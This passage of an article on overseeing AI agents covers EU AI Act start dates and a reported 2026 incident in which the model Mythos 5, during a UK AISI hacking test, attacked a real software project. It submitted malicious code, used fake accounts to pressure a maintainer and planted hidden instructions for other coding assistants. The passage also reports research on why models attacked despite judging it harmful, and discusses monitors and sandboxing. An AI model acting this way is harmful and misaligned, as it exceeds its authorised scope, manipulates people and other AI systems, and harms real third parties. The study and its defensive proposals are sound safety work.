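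These duties do not apply yet. Amendments now in force moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include credit scoring and recruitment, but probably not an ordinary refund agent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives a start date of August 2, 2028, but it was written while the amendments were still a proposal.

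### When an agent doesn't act on its own judgment

All of these rules assume that the agent's assessment of a case at least partly influences what it does. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

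UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. It also reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained its conduct. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the code, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs, the model then continued the task in a simulation with no internet access. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer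 and what the test allowed.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

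The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 1% or less for Anthropic's later models. The later models may be better behaved, but they also more often recognized the tasks as alignment tests. The experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks.

A threshold on the agent's own report gives little protection against this. The agent may never ask itself the question while it works. In the replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The agent's reasoning may also favor whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file.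 Recalibration can't fix this, because it corrects the answers an agent gives when asked, and those answers didn't control what the agent did.

A company could have separate software ask the model whether an action is harmful and out of scope, and block the action if the model says it is. In the replays with plenty of evidence, that would have stopped many of the attacks. It would probably have failed in the original incident, because without the added evidence the model usually didn't say that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore call for test environments in which a model can't cause outside harm even if it tries, along with monitoring by other AI systems. For a payment agent, the equivalent is a bank account that won't release money until a person approves the transfer.
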